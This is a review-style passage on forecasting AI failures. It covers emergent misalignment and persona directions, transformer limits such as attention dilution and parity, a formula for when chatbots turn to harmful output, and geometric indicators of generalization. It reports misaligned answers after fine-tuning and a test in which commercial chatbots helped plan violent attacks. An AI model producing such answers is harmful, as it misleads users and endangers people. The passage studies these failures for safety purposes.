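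This correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the layer that worked best. The method also ranks prompts after someone has chosen harmful data, so it does not show whether a new dataset is harmful. Persona vectors are meant to do that.

When Li and colleagues changed the format of the data, rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil did not show the same consistent link with distance. These results count against a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but they would fit a character that training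 ties to certain kinds of prompt.

Other evidence complicates the persona account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which pushing a model away from the misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. The experiment had only one run per condition, but the result is a reason to test any such correction before relying on it.

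Predictions for individual questions are weaker. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of how much scores varied between questions after fine-tuning, but they needed some of those scores to fit the relationship. Li and colleagues' distance measure predicted almost nothing when they reworded questions or added random tokens, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better, at 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires training and testing the model first.

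## Which failures follow from the design of language models?

Some failures follow from a model's training objective or architecture, so researchers can predict them before they test the model, or even train it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so it learns which continuations are common.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. At each position, an attention head gives every earlier token a score sᵢ for how relevant it seems. The softmax formula turns these scores into weights,

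aᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the head outputs the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by aᵢ. The weights always add up to one, however many tokens there are.

### Correct answers that look unlikely

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the training objective that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even on tasks where probability should not matter. Bayes' rule shows why:

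P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

The last factor is how common the answer is in ordinary text. Suppose a model is decoding a message in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model reads the letters imperfectly, and based on them alone it would favour the correct word, "harp", over "hard" by 20 to 1. If "hard" is 100 times as common in that kind of sentence, the model will instead favour "hard" by 5 to 1.

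With the same cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 did better when it wrote out the steps, but Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was.

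McCoy and co-workers found the same pattern as in GPT-4 when they repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 92% on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first.

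A current model that can run code can avoid this problem by writing a short decoding program, which works equally well however odd the sentence is. The prediction is still useful when a model has to answer without running code. It gives testers a reason to include cases where the correct answer looks wrong, such as a misspelt surname that the model must copy exactly.

### Attention spread over more tokens

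The softmax formula leads to a prediction about long inputs. Suppose that one token matters and its score is higher than all the others' by 5. Among n tokens, its weight is

e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1).

If one token's attention score is 5 higher than that of every other token, and the others all score the same, softmax gives it e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of each other token. It then gets about 60% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60% among 10,000, its score would need to be about 9.6 higher. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

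In *Softmax Is Not Enough*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the scores stay within fixed limits, attention must eventually spread out as the input grows. They also observed this in a small network that had learned to pick the largest item from a short list. The theorem does not give the length at which a real model will fail. For example, a token whose score is 15 higher than all the others would still get about 77% of the attention in an input of a million tokens.

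Averaging also loses information about quantity. The average of a hundred identical vectors is the same as the average of two hundred, so a head that receives only the vectors cannot count them. Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that a transformer's final representations of certain different inputs become almost identical as the inputs get longer. Rounding can then erase the remaining difference. Suppose a head averages a list of n numbers, all ones except for a single zero, which gives 1 − 1/n. A common 16-bit number format has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so beyond about 500 items the average rounds to exactly 1, the same result as for a list with no zero.

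Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 and the smaller Gemma on counting and copying, and both made more mistakes as the sequences got longer. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found similar trouble in models from mid-2025. They gave 18 models tasks that stayed equally simple while the input grew. In one task, the models had to repeat a list of identical words with one different word in it, and accuracy fell as the list got longer. This fits the prediction but does not isolate the cause, since long texts are also rarer in training.

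Engineers can multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, as Nakanishi proposed in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025). They can also use a search tool to pick out the relevant passages, or let the model count with code.

### Functions that flip with any bit

A string of zeros and ones has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, and odd parity otherwise. The string 0110 has even parity, and changing any one of its digits makes the parity odd. The sensitivity of a function on a given string is the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped. For a string of 101 digits, the sensitivity of parity is always 101. The sensitivity of a majority vote is about 8 on average, because flipping one digit can change the result only when the count is 51 to 50.

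*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) showed why high sensitivity is a problem for attention. When attention is spread over n tokens, changing one of them moves the average by only about 1/n. Hahn proved that the effect on the final output is also of order 1/n, provided the other parts of the network are limited in how steep they can be. As strings get longer, the outputs for strings with an odd and an even number of 1s therefore become almost the same, and the model can do little better than guess.

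Some transformers can still compute parity. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak found weights that compute it at any length, using a normalisation step that can greatly magnify small differences. But ordinary training does not find such weights easily. Hahn and Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that transformers computing highly sensitive functions of long inputs, such as parity, must lie at sharp minima. Training tends to find less sensitive functions instead, which may fit short examples but fail on longer ones.

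Written reasoning avoids the difficulty by splitting the problem into steps. A model can go through 0110 and write the parity so far after each digit (0, 1, 0, 0). Each new number depends only on the previous one and the next digit, so no single step is highly sensitive to a long input. The remaining risk, which a program also avoids, is an error at one of the steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the model gets through 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

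Few users ask for parity, but some ordinary questions have the same structure, such as whether a switch is on after a long list of instructions to flip it. An engineer can expect a model's direct answers to such questions to be unreliable, and can require the model to write out its steps or use code instead. The theory does not predict how often a particular model will answer incorrectly.

### A formula for when answers turn bad

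A more ambitious prediction, of when AI models will turn to undesirable answers, made the news in October 2026. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, invented a simple formula that correctly forecast 18 of 19 such cases, according to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026). Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* likened what the formula tracks to a compass needle inside the model. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes the tests behind the figure.

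The formula uses three vectors from one of the model's late layers. C is the average of the internal vectors for the conversation so far. B is the average for six phrases that express a desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The dot product of two vectors, such as C·D, is large when they are long and point in similar directions.

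Johnson and Huo derive the formula from a general equation for many layers, but one simplified attention head is enough to obtain it. Suppose that the head compares the vectors directly, and that the model has already produced n good phrases. Looking back from the latest one, the head gives the conversation a weight proportional to exp(B·C) and each good phrase a weight proportional to exp(B·B). Its output then points in the direction of

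exp(B·C) C + n exp(B·B) B.

The next phrase will be bad if this vector has a larger dot product with D than with B. The two are equal when n reaches

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B)).

If C·(D − B) is positive, the conversation already leans towards the bad answer, and the output is bad from the start. If C·(D − B) is negative, the output starts out good. It stays good if B·(D − B) is also negative, but turns bad after about n* phrases if B·(D − B) is positive.

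For example, let C·(D − B) be −2 and B·(D − B) be 0.5, and let the exponential equal 1. The conversation pulls the output towards the good answer with a strength of 2, but each good phrase pulls it 0.5 the other way, so the output switches to the bad answer after four good phrases. Johnson and Huo first published a formula of this kind in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), which describes the model's attention spreading more thinly over the growing number of good phrases until it suddenly shifts towards the bad content.

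In this algebra, good phrases can lead to a bad one only if D is a longer vector than B, because B·D must exceed B·B. The lengths depend partly on the chosen phrases, since the average of six vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of six that point the same way. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors before each attention step, which removes much of the difference in length, but Johnson and Huo used the vectors before rescaling.

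### Eighteen out of nineteen

Johnson and Huo asked seven models three loaded questions: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" The formula was right in 19 of the 21 cases, or 90%. They report 18 out of 19, leaving out two cases close to the boundary between outcomes, of which the formula got one right and one wrong. The full score is the better summary because an engineer using the formula would also meet borderline cases.

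A forecast counted as right if it correctly classed the bad output as immediate or later. A forecast of three steps would therefore be right even if the output turned bad after 200. The 90% does not measure how well the formula predicts when the output turns bad, which n* is supposed to give.

The forecast also used part of the answer. Johnson and Huo let each model produce the first token of its answer and added that token to the prompt before applying the formula. This is a reasonable design for an alarm that runs while a model is writing, but the first token may already reveal a lot about whether the answer starts badly, which is half of what the formula had to predict.

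They compared the score with a coin flip, which would get 19 or more of 21 cases right about once in 9,000 tries. That baseline is too easy if one outcome was much more common than the other. For example, if 17 of the 21 answers had been bad from the start, always forecasting "immediately" would have scored 17, only slightly worse than the formula's 19. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but they involve only three questions and three families of models, and models within a family learned from similar text.

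Johnson and Huo judged whether an answer was bad by its resemblance to the chosen phrases, so they also checked the six smaller models by classifying whole sentences by meaning. The sentence classifications agreed with the token-by-token forecasts of an immediately bad answer in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the two have similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. A safety alarm with this weakness could go off when a model is correcting a false belief.

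Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, report a similar result from six models, where the formula gave the right class in 94% of unambiguous cases. The formula has no adjustable constants, so they could not have tuned it to fit the answers, but they still chose the phrases, the layer and which cases counted as ambiguous.

The seven models are GPT-2 and a larger version of it, two OPT models from Meta, and three Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Six have at most 410 million weights, and the largest has 12 billion. All date from 2023 or earlier and continue text without the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. A high score on these models is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots.

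### Can one attention head stand for a whole model?

A large model has thousands of attention heads, with other computations between them. Johnson and Huo call their picture "extremely simplified" and compare it to explaining aviation with a paper plane. They give two reasons for thinking the picture still works.

Johnson and Huo simulated a complete transformer block, with ten heads and the usual extra parts, 50 times with different random weights. The simple formula predicted the change at step 4. The full block changed at step 5 in 40 of the runs, and within 12 steps in all of them. But they made the attention weights by adding a little noise to matrices that pass the vectors through almost unchanged, so the block was close to the simplified head by construction. The simulation shows that the formula can stay roughly accurate when the extra parts are included, but training can produce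 very different weights.

The other reason comes from a trained model, Pythia-12B. Johnson and Huo followed C·(D − B) through its 36 layers as it processed the flat Earth question. The value was slightly negative in the first few layers, which favours the good answer. It then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. It grew to at least 327 times its early size for other contested questions, but only 25 times for "What is the capital of France?" They conclude that the layers amplify the competition between good and bad answers.

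The growth for contested questions is striking, but the change of sign is evidence against one head explaining the outcome. The formula would have forecast the wrong answer if applied to the early layers. It uses vectors from near the end of the network, after dozens of layers have largely determined the answer, so it is closer to a measurement of the trained model than to a prediction from the design of attention. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) goes further and derives a threshold for a network with a limited number of layers. It reports good agreement across model families and argues that the law should treat such failures as a foreseeable engineering risk.

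### Real conversations

The failures do occur in commercial chatbots. Johnson and Huo cite a March 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which tested ten chatbots with conversations that escalated towards planning a violent attack. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity, and eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

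Johnson and Huo compared the formula with independent tests of the main commercial chatbots by matching general features of the results, such as harm rates that differ between topics, to terms in the formula. This comparison was loose, although Europa Press reported that the tests showed exactly the patterns the formula suggests. Johnson and Huo also calculated the sign of C·(D − B) for eight prompts from an earlier report on ChatGPT. The sign was as expected every time, but they used the internal vectors of Pythia-12B, a different model from the one that had given the harmful answers.

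Johnson and Huo also tested the theory on 207,443 chatbot messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Researchers at Stanford released these conversations in March 2026, eleven months after Johnson and Huo had published their predictions. As predicted, the next message was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier content was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable message from the user just before raised the odds by a factor of 2.7. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

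Publishing the prediction first was good practice, and the result on length is useful because it suggests that length alone does not make conversations go wrong. But the analysis used labels attached to the messages, not the models' internal vectors, so it did not test the formula itself. Many theories would predict that bad content leads to more bad content. For example, the model might imitate its context, or the person might keep returning to a harmful subject. Johnson and Huo argue that the relative sizes of the effects rule out such explanations, but one odds ratio is for a share and the other is for a single message, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The analysis also did not test the more unusual claim that a run of good phrases can itself cause a bad one.

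Changing the order of questions shows this more directly. Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. Europa Press reports that every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. Like the effects of rewording a prompt, this means that testing each question on its own can miss failures that appear in a conversation.

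Johnson hopes that phones will one day use the formula to provide built-in warnings about chatbots that run offline. The calculation takes little compute, but someone would have to write suitable phrases for every kind of harm. A convincing test would use current chatbots, fix the phrases and the rule for borderline cases in advance, and count false alarms. It would also compare the formula with always predicting the most common outcome and with a simple classifier trained on the same internal vectors.

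## Can measurements of a model forecast where it will fail on new data?

Researchers can look for indicators of failure without a theory of why models fail. They measure a property of trained models, such as accuracy on familiar data or the arrangement of internal representations, and check whether models with higher values do better or worse on data unlike the training set. The simplest indicators use only the model's answers.

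### A bound that covers too much

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and co-workers proved a general limit on a classifier's error after a distribution shift. For a problem with two classes, it says that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + d + λ.

The term d measures the difference between the two datasets using the family of functions that the classifier belongs to. Any two functions in the family disagree on some share of the old data and some share of the new data, and d is the largest gap between those shares over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest total error on the two datasets that any single function in the family can achieve.

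Suppose a classifier misreads 5% of the scans at the hospital where engineers trained it, and d is 0.1 and λ is 0.03 for a second hospital. It should misread at most 18% of the scans there.

Engineers can rarely do this calculation, because λ depends on the correct labels for the new data, which they usually lack. The term d doesn't depend on those labels, but it can still make the bound useless. A large network can fit almost any labels, as the experiments with random labels showed. So if old and new scans are easy to tell apart, the family will contain two networks that agree on nearly all the old scans and disagree on nearly all the new ones. This makes d close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate.

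### Accuracy on the line

Many real shifts do far less damage than the bound allows, and the damage is surprisingly regular. In 2021 John Miller and co-workers compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, including newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, most of the points fell close to a line:

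Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It stretches the scale near 100%, where an extra percentage point is harder to gain. The constants a and b depend on the shift, but they were roughly the same for models with different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should get 78% on the new data, and one with 95% should get 87%. The model that does better on the old data also does better on the new data, so an engineer can choose between them by testing on the old data alone.

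To forecast the accuracy itself, the engineer needs a and b, and fitting them directly takes labelled examples of the new data. In 2022, Christina Baek and co-workers found a way to estimate a and b without those labels. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks also followed a line, with almost the same a and b.

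Ten networks form 45 pairs. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of the old inputs and 78% of the new ones, another agrees on 95% and 87%, and the rest fall on the same line. The line again has a = 1 and b = −0.5, so a network with 92% accuracy on the old data should get about 82% on the new data.

This method needs a sample of the new inputs, so it cannot forecast the effect of a shift that nobody has seen yet. It also does not identify which inputs a network will get wrong, which requires detectors that run during use. It relies on a pattern that researchers have observed but not proved in general. If all ten networks called every meerkat a bear, for example, they would agree perfectly while getting every meerkat wrong.

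Miller and co-workers reported that the relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals. They offered a partial explanation using normally distributed data. If a shift weakens the signal or increases the noise in the same proportion everywhere, all models lose accuracy in a similar way and the linear relationship holds. If it changes the pattern of the noise, models that rely on different features are affected differently, and their accuracy on the original data is a weaker predictor of their accuracy on the new data.

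### Equal scores, different failures

Alexander D'Amour and co-workers at Google called a related problem underspecification. Many different networks do about equally well on the training data and the test, so the data and test score do not determine which network training will produce. The researchers trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on some corrupted pictures, such as pixelated ones. Networks that look for eye disease behaved similarly, with larger differences on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

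Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may make the same mistakes, or they may have no mistakes in common and disagree on 20% of all inputs. If the inputs that only the first gets wrong become more common in use, the first will score lower than the second.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested public image classifiers, including two that score 79.3% and 79.7% on ImageNet. When they trained a new final layer on each to recognise types of aircraft, the first reached 44.3% and the second only 23.0%, so choosing by ImageNet score would have meant picking the worse network for this task. The two networks differ in size and training as well as by chance, which makes the comparison less clean than D'Amour's.

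### The shape of a class

Chou and colleagues looked for a better indicator inside the network. The next-to-last layer represents each picture as a point in space, and the points for one class form a cloud. The researchers measured the shape of these clouds using only familiar pictures. They compare such measurements to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before they understood the biology.

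Their measurements come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. Imagine projecting the clouds onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions, until they overlap too much to separate. The critical number of neurons, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. The theory gives

N = P·D/(Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)).

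Here P is the number of classes and R is the effective radius, which measures how widely a cloud spreads relative to its centre. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies. D gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Ψ is the utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how efficiently the network has compressed each class. Utility approaches 0 when a network compresses every class into a single point, far more than separating them requires.

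With two classes, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N is about 11. Halving the dimension halves N, so low-dimensional clouds make the familiar classes easier to separate. One might therefore expect a network with low-dimensional clouds to do well on new data too.

Chou and colleagues found the opposite for new classes. They trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms, four step sizes, four strengths of penalty on large weights and three random starts. Every network correctly classified more than 99% of the training pictures and between 88% and 95% of the test pictures. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer on pictures of other classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and measured its accuracy on those classes. Networks whose CIFAR-10 clouds had a higher effective dimension and utility were generally more accurate on the new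 classes. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on the new classes only weakly and inconsistently.

Their explanation is that a network with low values has specialised too much. For example, it may recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and discard details that it does not need for its ten classes but that would help with others. The measurements fit this explanation, but they do not show which features a network uses. A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, also predicted performance well, so much of the predictive power may not depend on the more elaborate theory.

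Salvatore and colleagues linked high dimension to fragility, but they measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently puts in a class, not that of its internal representations of real pictures. That set could have too many dimensions while the same network's representations have too few.

The measure is useful only for comparing networks that have already learned the original task about equally well, because networks with random weights have very high-dimensional clouds and do badly on new classes. It also predicts performance only on new classes, not on damaged pictures of the old ones. When Chou and colleagues added noise, blur and similar faults to CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not always work.

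### Twenty pairs of public networks

In a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 network designs from the library of PyTorch, a popular programming tool. Each design comes with two sets of weights, v1 and v2, and v2 is more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers measured the effective dimension and utility of both sets on ImageNet pictures. If one set scored higher on both measures, they predicted that it would do better on new tasks, and if the measures disagreed, they made no prediction. To test these predictions, they trained new final layers for nine other collections of pictures, including flowers, food, cars and skin disease.

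The published results list 14 designs with a clear prediction, which gives 126 comparisons, and the predictions were right in 92 of them (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, though that figure seems to cover all 20 designs. Better accuracy on familiar data therefore tended to go with worse results on new data.

But ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here, because the older weights (v1) usually did better. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule was right in seven more, all because of one design, a wide version of ResNet. It chose v2 for that design, which was right on eight of nine collections, and v1 for the other 13. That single choice is weak evidence that the rule can tell which of two networks is better, although nobody would have known in advance to always choose v1.

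The rule also did badly on the two largest vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. It was right on one of nine collections for the largest and four of nine for the second largest. These two had the highest ImageNet scores in the table, so the rule may be least reliable for the strongest networks.

Even a correct prediction may matter little if the engineer then retrains the whole network. In further tests, the v1 weights sometimes learned a new task faster at first, but both sets reached about the same final accuracy.

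### Graphs of neighbouring pictures

Shifts that keep the same classes call for a different indicator. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) proposed one for choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. For each class, they linked two pictures if each was among the other's nearest neighbours in the network's representation, then calculated two properties of the resulting graph.

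One property, called torsion, is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix describing a graph's links. It tends to be higher when the graph has more alternative routes between its points. For three pictures linked in a chain, these eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the torsion is 0.69. Linking the two ends to make a triangle changes both eigenvalues to 1.5 and raises the torsion to 0.81.

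The other property is curvature, which measures how much two linked pictures share their neighbourhoods. For linked pictures u and v it is

κ = 1 − W/d,

where d is the distance between them in the graph and W is the average distance one would have to move u's neighbours to turn them into v's. If the two sets of neighbours are nearly the same, W is small and the curvature is close to 1.

Hazratian and Zia trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested its checkpoints on corrupted pictures and on newly collected pictures of the same ten classes. Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on these pictures, with rank correlations of −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. The relationship was stronger with more severe corruption. It disappeared or reversed when they shuffled the labels or rewired the graph, which suggests that the measures depend on how the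 network arranges real classes.

However, simpler measures did slightly better. The average length of the representations had a correlation of −0.91, and anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the representations spread over directions, had a correlation of 0.93. The comparison leaves out ordinary test accuracy, which Chou and colleagues found was the hardest baseline to beat on corrupted pictures.

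High correlations are also easier to obtain within a single training run. A network usually becomes more accurate on both old and new pictures as it trains, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate with its accuracy. Hazratian and Zia designed their combined score for ranking checkpoints from one run and do not offer it for comparing unrelated models. An engineer could use it to decide when to stop training, but the simpler measures would probably work as well.

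### Angles between concepts

A language model's representations can support a more specific forecast. Persona vectors use a single direction to predict a change in a model's character. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the angles between directions to predict which combinations of ideas a model will fail to handle.

Lu and colleagues start from superposition, in which a model stores features in overlapping directions. In theory, a perfect decoder can recover the features exactly if only a few are active at once and there is no noise. With noise, features that point in similar directions become hard to tell apart. Recovering two features whose directions are separated by an angle θ multiplies the noise by 1/sin θ, which is about 1.02 at 80 degrees and 2.9 at 20 degrees. Lu and colleagues assume that real models decode imperfectly, and therefore make more mistakes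 when a task combines concepts with similar directions.

Their measure, compositional interference, is

CI = max over i of (1/n) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where a₁, …, aₙ are the vectors for the n concepts in the task and the sum runs over every j other than i. The formula finds the concept that overlaps most with the others. With only two concepts it reduces to half the size of the cosine between them, which is 0.09 at 80 degrees and 0.47 at 20 degrees.

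They first tried the idea on small transformers trained to follow commands such as "jump twice". The transformers failed more often on commands with higher interference, and interference usually predicted failure better than the frequency of the words in the training data. They also trained 75 networks on identical data with different random starts, and used each network's angles to predict the failures of every network. When the 75 sets of angles were ranked from worst to best at predicting one network's failures, that network's own angles came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The angles therefore contain some information about the individual network, but most of what they predict seems to be common to all networks trained on the same data.

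### Two-hop questions

The main test used questions that need two facts. A model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked what year the author of *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues kept only the cases where a model answered both simple questions correctly. They recorded its internal representation at the end of each simple question, calculated the angle between the two representations, and used that angle to predict whether the model would get the combined question wrong.

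For Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with three billion weights, sorting the questions by interference and dividing them into bins gave a correlation of −0.855 between a bin's interference and its accuracy. For individual questions the correlation was only −0.210, which means that interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was right. The binned correlation is stronger because averaging over a bin removes most of the other influences on each answer. The trend is real, but interference is a weak predictor of whether the model will answer any one question correctly.

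The prediction also depends on how the researchers prepared the vectors. Representations of similar questions cluster together, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions was 0.178, with the opposite sign. The relationship still had the expected direction within each cluster, but differences between clusters hid it.

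The researchers judged the ranking as a tool for testers by its average precision. Precision is the share of flagged questions that the model gets wrong, and the score averages it while moving down the list from the highest interference to the lowest. A random ranking scores about the same as the overall failure rate, so only the difference between the two columns is evidence that the ranking helps.

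| Model and task | Ranking score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, two-hop questions | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B, two-hop questions | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, two-hop questions | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts in Dutch | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts in Korean | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, facts in Chinese | 0.226 | 0.237 |

Llama-3.2-3B got 78% of the two-hop questions wrong, so a tester could easily find failures without any ranking. The method helped most with facts in Dutch, where failures were rarer and the score was almost twice the failure rate.

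For these language tests, Lu and colleagues treated a question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. They took the fact's vector from the English question and the language's directions from ordinary text in that language, so a tester could rank thousands of facts before paying to translate them. The ranking beat the failure rate in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B and in nine of ten for Qwen2.5-14B.

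The exception was Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that because Qwen's training data included a great deal of Chinese, the model may look up some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-like fact with a language. The angle between fact and language would then be irrelevant. This explanation is plausible, but they did not trace how the model retrieves its answers. If it is right, a tester has to know something about how a model does a task before trusting the angles.

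The forecasts can rank a question without an answer to it, but the method still requires some testing. The researchers chose which layer to measure by checking predictions against known results on a tenth of the data. A tester also needs access to the model's internal representations, which companies do not normally provide for the leading commercial models. For OLMo and Qwen, the two-hop questions with the highest interference were not quite the hardest. The irregularity was small, but it affected roughly the first tenth of the list, where a tester with little time would look. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may sometimes reinforce each other.

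Predictions about whole groups of questions were less reliable. For Llama-3.2-3B, the interference of a type of two-hop question had a correlation of −0.61 with the model's accuracy on that type. The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for OLMo and Qwen.

### Skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) reported a less encouraging result. It examined skills in the form of soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed in front of a model's input while its weights stay fixed. One skill moved the first digit of a string to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The researchers trained each skill separately, then tested the model on applying two of them in a single step.

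The skills nearly always worked alone, but no model tested averaged more than 7.6% accuracy on pairs. The researchers then tried to predict which pairs would interfere, using features of each single skill extracted with probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representations). They ran eight tests on held-out pairs, using a Gemma model with one billion weights and a Qwen model with seven billion. None of the eight results was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.88). A further rank correlation over 24 pairs was −0.16, also consistent with chance.

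This contradicts Lu and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Their measure, the angle between two concepts, describes how the concepts relate, while the probe features describe each skill separately. Two skills can each look fine alone and still interfere with each other. The concepts in the two-hop questions also came from a model's ordinary training, whereas the soft prompts were trained separately and added later.

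The skill study also had less chance of finding an effect. By its main criterion, all 27 digit pairs interfered on both models, which left little variation to predict. With 24 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.4 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a correlation as weak as the −0.21 for individual two-hop questions.

Another experiment in *When Skills Fail to Compose* retrained skills alongside particular partner blocks on two small Qwen models, which raised median accuracy on the pairs to 98.0% and 95.3%. It then replaced each partner with a separately trained block that did the same job. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. A skill's purpose and its accuracy on its own were therefore not enough to predict whether it would work with another. The angle between two blocks might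 still predict this, but the study did not test it.

Whether two skills appeared together in training may be a better guide to whether the model can combine them. The same digit skills combined almost perfectly with most of the operations that had appeared with them in training. Engineers can also avoid combining doubtful skills in a single step. When the researchers called the model twice, applying one skill each time, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

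## Can rare failures be forecast from a limited number of tests?

Indicators such as the angle between two concepts can rank questions by risk, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will fail in use. Developers usually estimate this by testing a sample of inputs and counting the failures, but when failures are rare, the count is often zero.

### What a clean test proves

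Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

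The bound holds only if the trials are independent draws from the same distribution as later use and the tester recognises every failure. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions does not give 10,000 independent trials, because the network may fail on rewordings of the same question together.

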